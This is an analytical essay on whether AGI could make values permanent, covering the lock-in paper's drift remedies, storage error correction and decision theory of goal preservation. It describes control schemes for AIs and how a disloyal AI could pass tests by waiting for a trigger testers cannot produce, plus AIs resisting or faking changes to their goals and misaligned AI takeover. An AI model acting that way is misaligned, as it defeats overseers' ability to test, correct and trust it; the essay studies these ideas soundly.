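Even an aligned AI has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. If those goals were cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking, for example in an explicit utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes), the institution could protect the file containing the formula and let the AI learn freely. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Jim Buhler pointed out that lock-in would be the default for such an AI, with no need for an elaborate institution. Finnveden agreed that the paper's proposals on drift would be mostly irrelevant in that case. He had been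 imagining an AI more like a human, whose values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, any of which might change with experience.

For AIs of that kind, the paper proposes several remedies.

*Consulting fresh copies.* When the institution faces an unfamiliar or high-stakes question, it starts up a copy of the stored original mind, explains the situation and asks for a judgement. The explanation is the only new experience that could have changed the copy's values. To limit its influence, the institution can brief several copies separately, presenting the evidence in different orders, and then have them discuss the case. Some copies can also advise on how to brief the others.

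Many jobs need little long-term memory, so the institution can regularly reset the AIs doing them to a state it has already tested. A system that runs for only a day has little time to drift, and it is easier to test because testers need to simulate only a day of experience. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a simple version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workforce with new copies.

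If copies of an AI with slightly different backgrounds drift at random, a majority vote will overrule those that go astray. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. When there are too many options for a vote, one copy can draft a plan and the others can vote on whether it is safe, much as some armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear weapon.

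Resetting an AI doesn't suit work like scientific research, which can require years of accumulated knowledge. Instead, copies that have spent much less time on the subject can supervise the AI by approving or rejecting each new design. They may not be able to tell whether a design is the best available, but they can block any that looks catastrophic. They can also test the AI's loyalty by simulating a crisis and watching what it does.

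A disloyal AI could try to defeat such tests by waiting for a signal that its testers cannot produce. For example, it might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. It would then appear loyal in every test. The paper suggests supervising an AI closely whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, and examining its computations for signs of disloyal intentions. The second safeguard requires much better tools for understanding AI than the first does.

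"AGI and Lock-In" also suggests that an institution with a complicated goal should have a central interpreter of that goal. Most of its AIs would then try to do what the interpreter wanted, instead of each applying its own understanding of the founders' values. Local systems would ask it for guidance in hard cases, and systems in different places would be less likely to develop different values and end up fighting. Because a single interpreter could fail, the institution could maintain several and make them settle any disagreements before it acted.

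Repeatedly restarting and interrogating human minds would be seriously wrong, and doing the same to AIs might be wrong too. The paper leaves this question open because an unscrupulous ruler could use these methods even if they were wrong.

### A dilemma put through the scheme

Suppose the founders wanted free elections to settle all major questions, and stored an AGI that understood what they meant. Forty thousand years later, many citizens are digital and can copy themselves. A week before an election, one candidate's supporters make three billion copies of themselves, each of which asks for a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that giving every digital being a vote would give most political power to those that copied themselves fastest.

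The AI in charge of the electoral roll has never received such a request, so it refers the matter to the central judges. The institution starts up twelve fresh copies of the original AGI. They know nothing about the past forty thousand years, so other AIs have to brief them. Six hear first that the new copies think and suffer like anyone else, while the other six hear first that one faction is trying to win by multiplying itself.

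If eleven of the twelve decide that a copy may vote only after living independently for twenty years, the majority view becomes the ruling. Less-informed copies then review it from a short summary. But an accurate summary might be that the institution has denied the vote to three billion people, which would alarm anyone who cared about democracy. *AGI and Lock-in* recognises that good decisions can easily sound terrible in summary. One of its solutions is for less-informed copies to object only when very confident that the others have gone wrong.

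The judges might instead split according to which half of the story they heard first. The founders' values would then not settle the case, or at least not in a way the scheme could detect. For such deadlocks, the paper recommends a choice that may not be the best but is definitely not catastrophic. The institution could postpone the election and ban mass copying, which would prevent one faction from taking over. But the ban would also impose a lasting restriction that the founders never considered, on people who might have voted against it.

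The institution has to keep a record of each ruling and show it to later panels, because freshly reset judges won't know about it and might contradict it. Each panel then starts from the founders' values plus a growing body of case law, and the meaning of "free elections" could gradually shift in that case law even if no judge's values had drifted. The institution could have new panels decide old cases again without seeing the earlier rulings, and investigate any differences, but it would need to do this for as long as it lasted.

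### Holding off rivals

To lock in its values, an institution must also keep its power. It could store copies of its AIs, and everything else it needed to recover, all over the Earth, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. To prevent an attack, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could build enough loyal AIs to outnumber everyone else and use them for surveillance. It would have to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping into space to found a civilisation that might return as an enemy.

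They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses, or somewhat more. At that price, a full-time AI observer for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the cost of the observers would drop to 1 per cent of 2022's world output within about 11 to 37 years. Today's hardware is approaching physical limits, which might slow the fall, but AGI could speed up research and make the world much richer. They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone all the time.

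Unlike past dictatorships, such an institution might have little reason to control what people think. If its soldiers and officials were loyal AIs, a hostile population could do nothing to remove it. But it would have to suppress ideas as well as weapons if certain arguments could make its AIs disloyal, or inventions if it depended on an old, stable type of AI that a more capable type could defeat.

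The paper's main uncertainty about defending such an institution is cybersecurity. A single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world, whereas it would do only local damage in a divided one. The paper also makes an exception for alien civilisations, which might be as powerful as the institution when the two first meet. Even models that assume aliens are fairly common imply that such a meeting is probably billions of years away.

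### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and his co-authors are not equally confident in all four premises. They say the arguments about storage and defence "seem solid", but they are less sure about motivation, which covers both alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. On drift alone, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal source it wanted to.

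Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without growing or inventing anything, and so would seldom face new questions. Lasting for billions of years would require leaving the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, which would require technical progress. The longer timescale would also leave more time for aliens to arrive or for an unforeseen physical event. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They add that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent that such stability is feasible.

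| Claim in *AGI and Lock-in* | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|
| Values can be stored without loss | Seems solid |
| AIs can be aligned with them | Likely, given enough time and investment |
| An institution can eliminate unwanted drift | More likely than not |
| A dominant institution can withstand rivals | Seems solid, except against aliens |
| A society can be stable for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
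| A society can be stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, aliens aside; at least 20 per cent |

These are probabilities that stability is achievable, not that a given institution will last. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent might think that either nearly all such institutions would survive or nearly all would fail, and be unsure which.

If storage and defence were certain to work, and alignment and the prevention of drift were independent and equally likely, those last two would each need a probability of about 71 per cent for the whole argument to be more likely than not to succeed. It would therefore not be enough for the prevention of drift alone to be more likely than not. However, the two are probably not independent, because a society that understood AI well enough to align it reliably would have a good chance of keeping it aligned.

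Some of the reasons given for confidence about motivation are weaker than others. The weaker ones are that human institutions have been surprisingly good at keeping staff with other aims working towards a common goal, and that many regimes are quite stable. Yet no constitution or regime on record has come close to the durability that the premise requires. The ability to test, copy and reset AI systems is a better reason for optimism, because no past institution could do any of those things to its members.

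### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

In his August 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill restates the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* and adds other ways values could last, some of which do not require an institution like the one described above.

One way advanced AI could make lock-in feasible is by making rulers immortal. Digital minds do not age, and AI-driven medicine might stop humans from ageing too. The people who hold power when AGI arrives could then keep it indefinitely, along with their basic values. Even those who didn't care what happened after their deaths would have a self-interested reason to do so, because they would no longer expect to die. Immortality would remove the problem of succession, but a ruler's values could still drift. There is little reason to expect a ruler to remain the same kind of person for a million years without resets or some other safeguard.

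Parents or governments could also design their successors. MacAskill expects the vast majority of future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator who designed citizens to love the regime would not need to spy on them. This kind of lock-in could even happen without a dictator, if millions of parents each made sure their children shared the moral views of the time. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors to share their makers' views would remove one of its causes.

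Finally, people might be able to modify their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become so certain of their religion that no evidence could ever change their mind. A party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable, and others might do the same under social pressure. Someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to undo the change. Digital minds could modify themselves by editing the neural weights or code that represent their beliefs and preferences. Biological humans would need a much better understanding of the brain.

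MacAskill also thinks lasting agreements are possible between powers that do not trust one another. Two countries could build their armies out of AIs that both sides had verified would obey a treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such a treaty could remain in force even after both countries came to regret it. This matters for the fourth premise because the countries could lock in the treaty's terms without either dominating the world.

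Having several routes to lock-in makes it more likely that at least one works, but less so than if the routes were independent. Designing an AI successor and editing a digital mind both require people to give a mind precisely the values they intend, so both would probably fail if alignment proved impossible. Human immortality requires medicine instead of alignment, but on its own it is the weakest protection against drift.

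Because of these routes, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, weighted by their probability. It would fall to zero if people learned exactly how good the future would be. An expected fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that everything gets settled, or near-certainty that some things do. He attributes most of the fall, and so more than a sixth of the present variance, to causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

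The figure combines MacAskill's judgements about whether lock-in is feasible, how soon AGI will arrive and what people will choose to do with it, and is not derived from a model. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of AGI, which at the time was given a 77 per cent chance by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. His own estimate shows how seriously he takes the feasibility premise, but it is not additional evidence for that premise.

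### Does the argument assume the alignment it needs?

All the remedies for drift require at least one trustworthy mind to begin with. If the stored original subtly misunderstands the founders, every fresh copy will too, and resetting will preserve the error. Supervisors and voters copied from the same original will approve of its mistakes. The third premise therefore depends on the second, for which the authors offer reasons for optimism but no method.

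That doesn't make the argument circular. The three concessions make alignment easier than it is for a company racing to build superintelligence, but nobody has solved the company's problem, and the easier one may still be too hard. Timing is also a problem, because an institution can use slow and wasteful methods of alignment only once it has no rivals, and it might need reliable AIs to reach that position. The paper's scenario avoids this by having most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution together. Human governments could then stop the race first and solve alignment afterwards.

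Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, raised a related problem in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. In his example, a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. It fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new design that is twice as efficient. But the argument rests on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation switches to the new design, still believing that it is serving its original goal.

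No stored file has changed in this example, and neither fresh copies of the original mind nor a vote among copies would help if they all had the same flaw. Eleven copies that make independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time are very reliable when they vote, but if all eleven share a blind spot, they are no more reliable than one. If the institution faces one important case a year, and each case has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a shared blind spot and permanently corrupting the institution's aims, that risk alone would slightly exceed the million-year threshold of 7 in 10 million.

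Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that it is an open question how reliably civilisations will reason if they go on thinking about their values. They could repeat their reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations trying to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a right answer. This hope is reasonable but much less specific than the scheme for dealing with random drift.

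### If alignment fails

*AGI and Lock-in* predicts that misaligned AIs will end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable AIs without solving alignment in time. So even if the second premise fails, the result would probably not be an ordinary human future in which values keep changing as they always have.

This reply helps to show that AGI would be momentous, but the feasibility premise is a different claim. A world ruled by misaligned AIs has locked in its values only if those AIs keep theirs, and the paper explicitly does not address whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. The answer may depend on why alignment failed. If humans ran out of time, the AIs might later solve the problem and make their own goals permanent. If nobody can reliably give a mind a chosen goal, the AIs could not reliably design successors that shared their goals either. They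 could still copy themselves exactly, which humans cannot do, but the copies would keep learning and their values might diverge.

The reply is more useful to a long-termist who wants to know whether this century could shape the far future than to someone who wants to preserve a particular constitution. Even if misaligned AIs achieved lock-in, that would not support the claim that people can lock in a wide variety of values of their choosing.

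In the same forum discussion, the philosopher Michael Plant observed that *AGI and Lock-in* says people will be able to align AI and to prevent drift by turning it off and on again, while more pessimistic writers on AI say that neither will work. Finnveden replied that the two sides are talking about different things. The paper is about whether people could solve alignment given enough time and effort, and pessimists tend to agree that they could. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who had written that the problem would be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky fears that humanity will have to succeed at the first critical attempt.

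Finnveden's reply removes the contradiction, but it also shows how conditional the second premise is. A society that could keep trying through a century of failed attempts might well achieve lock-in, but whether any real society will be in that position depends on politics as much as technology.

### What lock-in would cost

The surest way to prevent drift is to avoid whatever might cause it. When Dai asked how a civilisation could block every argument that might exploit a flaw in its reasoning, Finnveden answered, "By being unreasonably conservative." Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted that technical work could be kept separate from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions. If Dai is right,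 an institution that gave up philosophy might also have to give up much of its technical progress.

Dai then questioned whether it makes sense to discuss feasibility without discussing what would be lost. If the only workable method of lock-in destroys 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that seems more important to know than that lock-in is possible. Riedel had already stressed that the paper is mostly about technological feasibility, not desirability or likelihood. On reflection, Dai allowed that the criticism might be unfair, because others might not yet accept that lock-in is feasible even for someone willing to accept an extreme loss. Dai already believed this and was more interested in whether lock-in could be achieved with an acceptable loss.

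The answer to Dai's question depends on the founders' values. Suppose they want as much happiness as possible, they see no value in a future that drifts away from their values, and lock-in would reduce what they could achieve by 99 per cent. They should choose lock-in only if they think they have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping their values without it. If a future that drifted would still contain some happiness, they should be even more reluctant. A proof that lock-in with such a large loss was feasible would do little to help these founders decide what to do.

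Other founders, such as those who want only to prevent the use of a particular weapon or to have their religion honoured for ever, would lose little if the rest of the universe remained empty. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could make the world extremely rich, so people whose desires can be satisfied with limited resources could spend what stability requires and still have everything else they wanted. The same is true of a dictator who cares mainly about staying in power.

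A commenter named Trammell asked a similar question about smaller sacrifices, such as the extra storage for backup copies. A ruling power might accept some risk of drift later in exchange for ten times as much usable storage now. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need heavy protection. He also expected a power with limited wants to give up resources for safety because it would have plenty anyway. He expected one that wanted as many resources as possible to do the same, because most resources lie in space and would be used long after any drift had taken effect. He allowed that a power that cared much less about the distant future than about the present might not find the protection worthwhile.

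## Engineering calculations: how long information and institutions can last

The storage premise is the easiest of the four in *AGI and Lock-in* to check with arithmetic. An institution that plans to consult its founders' stored minds a million years from now has to keep the files intact and run them without mistakes. Engineers have known how to do both with imperfect equipment since the mid-twentieth century, provided that faults in different parts are unrelated.

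### Error correction

The simplest method is a repetition code, which stores each bit (a single 0 or 1) several times and takes the majority value. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are. There are three ways to pick two copies out of three, so the chance is about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must be wrong. There are ten ways to pick three out of five, so the chance falls to about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000.

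Repetition is wasteful, because every further cut in the error rate needs more copies of everything. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that long messages can do much better. His noisy-channel theorem gives every noisy channel a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. If noise flips each bit independently with probability *p*, the capacity per bit is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

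At a 1 per cent error rate, *C* is about 0.92, so a sender can make the chance of any mistake as small as they like by adding roughly 9 per cent to the length of a long enough message. Each extra bit depends on many bits of the message, so a computer can reconstruct a damaged bit from the others. Shannon's proof does not show how to build such codes, but the best modern ones come close to his limit.

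Running a stored mind is harder than storing it, because any operation in the computation can go wrong, and so can the circuits that check for errors. In 1952 John von Neumann showed that a machine made of unreliable parts can still compute reliably if the parts fail rarely enough and independently. The machine performs each operation on several pieces of hardware and passes the most common answer to the next, so that errors do not build up. Since the error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, the hardware needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation of *w* operations therefore takes about *w* log *w* operations to run reliably. Going from 10^15 operations to 10^30 would only double the hardware needed for each one.

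Both results require digital data. A computer can restore a 0 that has drifted to 0.1, because only 0 and 1 are allowed. An analogue record can't be corrected this way, because 0.1 might be the original value. The requirement is a minor restriction, since almost all AI systems already run on digital hardware.

### A petabyte for a billion years

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim that error correction could preserve values and says nobody has worked on it explicitly since *AGI and Lock-in*. The paper refers readers to a calculation Finnveden made when asked how much extra space it would take to keep a petabyte safe for a billion years.

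A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Finnveden assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10^−11 chance of flipping each day, a figure he took from an online answer about ordinary computer memory. Once a day, the computer compares all the copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value. A billion years contains 3.65 × 10^11 days, so the computer holds about 2.9 × 10^27 majority votes, one for each bit on each day. Multiplying this by the chance that a single vote goes wrong gives the expected number of errors.

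| Copies of each bit | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1.5 × 10^−11 | 4.4 × 10^16 |
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10^−11)² ≈ 6.8 × 10^−22 | 2 million |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10^−11)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^−32 | 0.0001 |

With one copy, each bit would flip more than five times on average and the file would turn into noise. With three copies, 2 million bits would be wrong, or about 1 in 4 billion. A neural network with that much damage might behave almost as before, but one wrong bit can ruin an encrypted file. With five copies, the chance of even one error in a billion years is about 0.01 per cent.

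Voting cannot recover the data if the computer burns down, so Finnveden supposed that the whole fivefold archive is kept at each of five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, or about once every three years, and that someone notices and replaces it within a day. The chance that all five fail on the same day is (0.001)^5, or 10^−15. Over a billion years, or 3.65 × 10^11 days, the expected number of such failures is 0.000365, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.000365), or about 99.96 per cent.

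The scheme takes up 25 petabytes. Together, the two risks give a hazard rate of about 5 in 10 trillion a year, some 1,500 times lower than the rate that would give it an even chance of lasting a billion years.

### Constant care

These figures assume that someone keeps the archive running for the whole billion years. Rosenthal and Rosenthal (2012) point out that paper survives neglect well, but digital records need continual care and therefore continual funding. *A tape I cannot read* describes a tape of an early version of the Unix operating system, written in 1973, that lay forgotten at the University of Utah for half a century. A specialist recovered its contents in December 2025, but needed special equipment to read the raw magnetic signal.

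Backups also need people to run them. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its work switched automatically to a second centre across the river. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) reports that chaos in the streets then kept staff from reaching the second centre, which eventually could not keep running unattended. Loyal robots kept on site would avoid that particular problem. Finnveden accepts that his scheme needs a working civilisation to supply power and new hardware, but replies that an institution would want such a civilisation anyway. The institution depends on the archive, but the archive also depends on the institution and so cannot outlast it by much.

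Faults must also be detected quickly. If the computer in Finnveden's example held its votes once a year instead of once a day, five copies of each bit would give about 13 expected errors instead of 0.0001. The sites are even more sensitive to delay. If inspectors checked them once a week, the institution's chance of surviving a billion years would drop from 99.96 per cent to about 42 per cent. With monthly checks, it could expect to lose all five sites at once about 300 times over that period.

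Some damage stays hidden until someone reads the file. Baker and colleagues modelled data stored on two disks, each holding a full copy, where silent faults are five times as common as obvious ones. If nobody looks for silent faults, the data have a 79 per cent chance of being lost within 50 years. Checking the disks three times a year reduces that to 0.8 per cent. But if the failure of one disk makes the other ten times more likely to fail soon afterwards, the risk rises to 7.8 per cent even with these checks.

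Finnveden's rate for random errors seems reasonable. *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010), by the storage engineer David Rosenthal, reports a test at the physics laboratory CERN in which about 1.2 billionths of the stored data was permanently and silently corrupted within six months. Finnveden's rate would corrupt more than twice as much in that time. Rosenthal is still far more pessimistic. He calculates that the bits in an unprotected petabyte would need a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe, to have an even chance of all surviving a century intact. CERN's systems fell short of that by a factor of a billion.

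If errors were independent, frequent voting among copies could easily make up a factor of a billion. Rosenthal doubts that any affordable number of copies would be enough, because real failures are correlated and the software that repairs the copies has bugs. A very rich institution with a few precious files could ignore the cost, but it would still face correlated failures and repair bugs.

### Failures that hit every copy

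Suppose there is also a 1 in a billion chance each day of an event that ruins all five sites. Such an event is a million times less likely than the failure of a particular site, and would happen about once every 2.7 million years, or about 365 times in a billion years. The chance of avoiding it for that long is e^(−365), which is less than 1 in 10^158. Even over a million years, this added risk lowers the chance of survival from near certainty to 69 per cent. Building a hundred more sites would not help if the same event ruined them as well.

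Several kinds of event could do this. All the sites might run the same software, with a bug that appears only on a certain date. An attacker might break into three of the five sites, and the majority vote would then overwrite the two good copies with the attacker's version. Or an official might save a faulty file over the original, and the repair mechanism would then spread the fault to the other copies and preserve it for the next billion years.

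Machines in real data centres often fail together. Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010), in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, followed Google's main storage system for a year and found that about 37 per cent of machine failures came in bursts, often because machines shared a rack or a power supply. They then modelled how long data would stay available with different numbers of copies in one data centre. With five copies, the average time before all became unavailable at once was about 25 trillion years if machines failed independently, but 6.6 million years with the bursts Google saw. Going from four copies to five multiplied this time by 3,300 if failures were independent, but by only 17 with the bursts.

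Unavailable data may come back, so these figures are not estimates of permanent loss. But a later study of nearly a million drives at the Chinese company Alibaba supports the same conclusion. *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that drives in the same machine or rack often failed together. Rosenthal reports in *Correlated Failures* (2021) that, in the study's simulations, a data centre that kept three copies of everything lost nothing when failures were independent, but had a 10.1 per cent chance of losing data with the real pattern of failures.

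In Ford and colleagues' model, data lasted 77 times longer with two copies in each of two data centres than with four copies in one. However, the model assumes that different data centres fail independently, and a bug or a cyberattack can hit both, however far apart they are.

One defence is to give each site different software, written by different people, in the hope that separate teams won't make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable alone, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence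 would predict. They concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would not help much. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. But if one model writes them all, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with shared failures for decades. US regulators keep a database of cases where one cause disabled several supposedly redundant parts of a power plant, and sort the causes into groups such as design, environment and human error. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes such failures as significant contributors to the risk of an accident, and reports that the number of cases fell significantly between 1980 and 1997. Shared failures can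 therefore become less common, and an institution with unlimited patience could go on reducing them.

The founders could not confirm that they had reduced the hazards enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the hazard rate is below the million-year threshold of 7 in 10 million a year, observers would need about 4.3 million years of combined archive operation without a loss. If failures were independent, 4,300 archives could supply this in a thousand years. But extra archives would add no evidence about the rate of events that destroy every archive on Earth, so observers would have only a thousand years of evidence about those. The founders would have to rely on their understanding of what might go wrong, and they could not test a billion-year guarantee before depending on it.

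### Disasters on Earth

Natural disasters are easier to assess, because the Earth has a long geological record. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, which is about 1 in a million a year. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters.

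Finnveden and his co-authors think that an AI civilisation would be much tougher. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocked sunlight and killed the plants that animals needed. Supervolcanoes threaten life in a similar way and erupt far more often than such asteroids hit. At least two have erupted in the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia and Taupō in New Zealand, so an institution meant to last a million years should prepare for twenty or more. Dust would cut power everywhere at once to an institution that ran on solar energy, but nuclear reactors or a few years' stored fuel would see it through. Much larger asteroids could melt the Earth's surface, but they are considerably rarer, and the institution could probably detect and deflect them.

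Biological pandemics would not affect machines either. Computer viruses might, but digital error correction can almost eliminate the kind of copying errors through which natural diseases evolve, so someone would probably have to design a dangerous virus. But machines have weaknesses that living things lack. A severe solar storm, for example, could damage power grids across much of the planet at once, so the institution would need spare equipment that was shielded and switched off.

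None of these threats seems to rule out a million years. The Sun sets a firmer limit. As it grows brighter, it will make the Earth too hot for plants and animals in 1 to 2 billion years, and it will probably swallow the planet in 7 to 8 billion. Machines might survive the heat longer than plants, but an institution that never left the solar system could hardly last beyond a few billion years.

### Space and the end of energy

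Millions of years are more than enough to reach other stars, but no message can travel faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a colony there would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. For colonies on opposite sides of the Milky Way, the wait would be as long as 200,000 years. At such distances, the central interpreter that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends for complicated goals could not settle urgent cases, and one colony could not repair another's files every day.

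The paper offers two solutions. An institution that wanted only to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring systems and accept delays of several years. A more ambitious one could give every colony a complete copy of the goals and a fixed procedure for settling differences if colonies met again. Distance would also protect the colonies, since no explosion or hostile program could reach all of them at once. Competition between colonies might still change which values spread, even if every copy of the goals stayed intact.

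Expansion would eventually bring the institution closer to any alien civilisations. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that contact is probably billions of years away, based on modelling by Tristan Cook (2022). The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), expects competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and therefore argues that "forever" is not at issue. Both estimates are uncertain because we know of only one civilisation, but both would allow a lock-in of about a billion years.

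Contact with outsiders need not end the lock-in if defence is easier than attack, as with rival powers on Earth. Otherwise the outcome is hard to predict. But in about 150 billion years, according to work by Ord that the paper cites, the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its whole group of galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

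The last limit is energy. The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will eventually run out, and astronomers expect the last ordinary stars to burn out in about 100 trillion years. Storing information takes very little energy. By a rough calculation, the physical minimum for correcting every random error in Finnveden's archive for a billion years at room temperature is well under a joule, less than it takes to lift an apple by a metre. Real computers use vastly more, and an institution that also had to think, build and keep order would use more still. Energy therefore allows lock-in for trillions of years but not for ever.

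### Stored values and values in force

Hanson raises a different objection to the idea that software lasts for ever. In practice, he argues, it "consistently rots". The file doesn't change, but the machines, programs and world around it do, until nobody can run it or its answers are out of date. An institution could keep the software running by preserving the old hardware or simulating it on new machines. Outdated answers are a harder problem, because a software mind that never learned anything new could not run an institution in a changing world.

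However, learning might change the mind's goals, and error correction wouldn't prevent that. It only ensures that the computer stores the right numbers and carries out each operation correctly. If the guardian's goals drifted, the daily vote would preserve its changed weights as accurately as the original ones. Experiments on AI models are needed to estimate how often a correctly running mind would drift.

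The institution can keep the original weights in a separate archive, and the calculations give good reason to think they could survive there for a million years if it guards well enough against failures that would destroy every copy at once. But someone in power still has to load the weights and follow the model's advice. No court enforces Hammurabi's laws today, for example, although most of the text is still legible on a stone pillar in the Louvre that was carved almost 3,800 years ago.

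## Formal results on agents that can change their own goals

Error correction protects a mind's values against accidental changes, but an AI that could edit its own code or weights could still change its goals on purpose. Decision theory and logic give some evidence about when it would do so, and researchers can use them without knowing how such an AI will be built.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

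Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI would try to keep its goals unless its designers counteracted the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. It is also called goal preservation. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This reason applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will drop a subgoal, such as buying wire from a particular supplier, as soon as it learns of a better one.

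The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) with an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Suppose it has made 20,000 so far and will end up with a million if it carries on, but will make no more if it switches. Switching might save 5,000 square kilometres of forest, but the AI's standard counts only paperclips, so it refuses. An AI that already wanted to preserve ecosystems would refuse the opposite switch for the same reason.

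The same reasoning tells the AI to accept if switching would lead to more paperclips:

| Offer | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare suggestion | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Keep |
| A payment of 1.5 million paperclips for switching | 1,000,000 | 1,520,000 | Switch |
| Destruction for refusing, 10,000 paperclips for switching | 20,000 | 30,000 | Switch |

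Häggström discusses a case like the last one, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to change its goal. In both cases the AI endorses the switch by its original values, so the switch would not count as value drift, but it would end a lock-in just as drift would.

### Why not just pretend?

The AI would do even better if it took the payment and secretly kept its old goal, so changing a goal makes sense mainly when others can see what the goal is. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make this visibility a condition for most such changes, along with the AI having some reason to care how others treat it.

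In bargaining, an agent can gain by changing its goal even if nobody pays or threatens it. Suppose the paperclip maker can produce 60 paperclips from its own wire. A supplier offers enough wire for 200 if the AI promises to turn half of it into springs. Once it has the wire, the AI would do best to break its promise and make 200 paperclips. The supplier can foresee this, so there is no deal. But if the AI visibly edits its goal so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 150 paperclips, cheating will score only 50, and keeping the promise will score 100. The supplier then delivers the wire, and the AI makes 100 paperclips instead of 60, which is an improvement even by its original goal.

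An agent might also deter attackers by adding a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms itself, or it might add an extreme dislike of giving in to blackmail. Miller and his co-authors think that an AI much stronger than everyone else has no need for such edits, and that one with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some. They think that among many evenly matched AIs, each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal, and that under some conditions all of them end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to survival. That is a reason to think a dominant institution could keep its goals more easily than one of many competitors.

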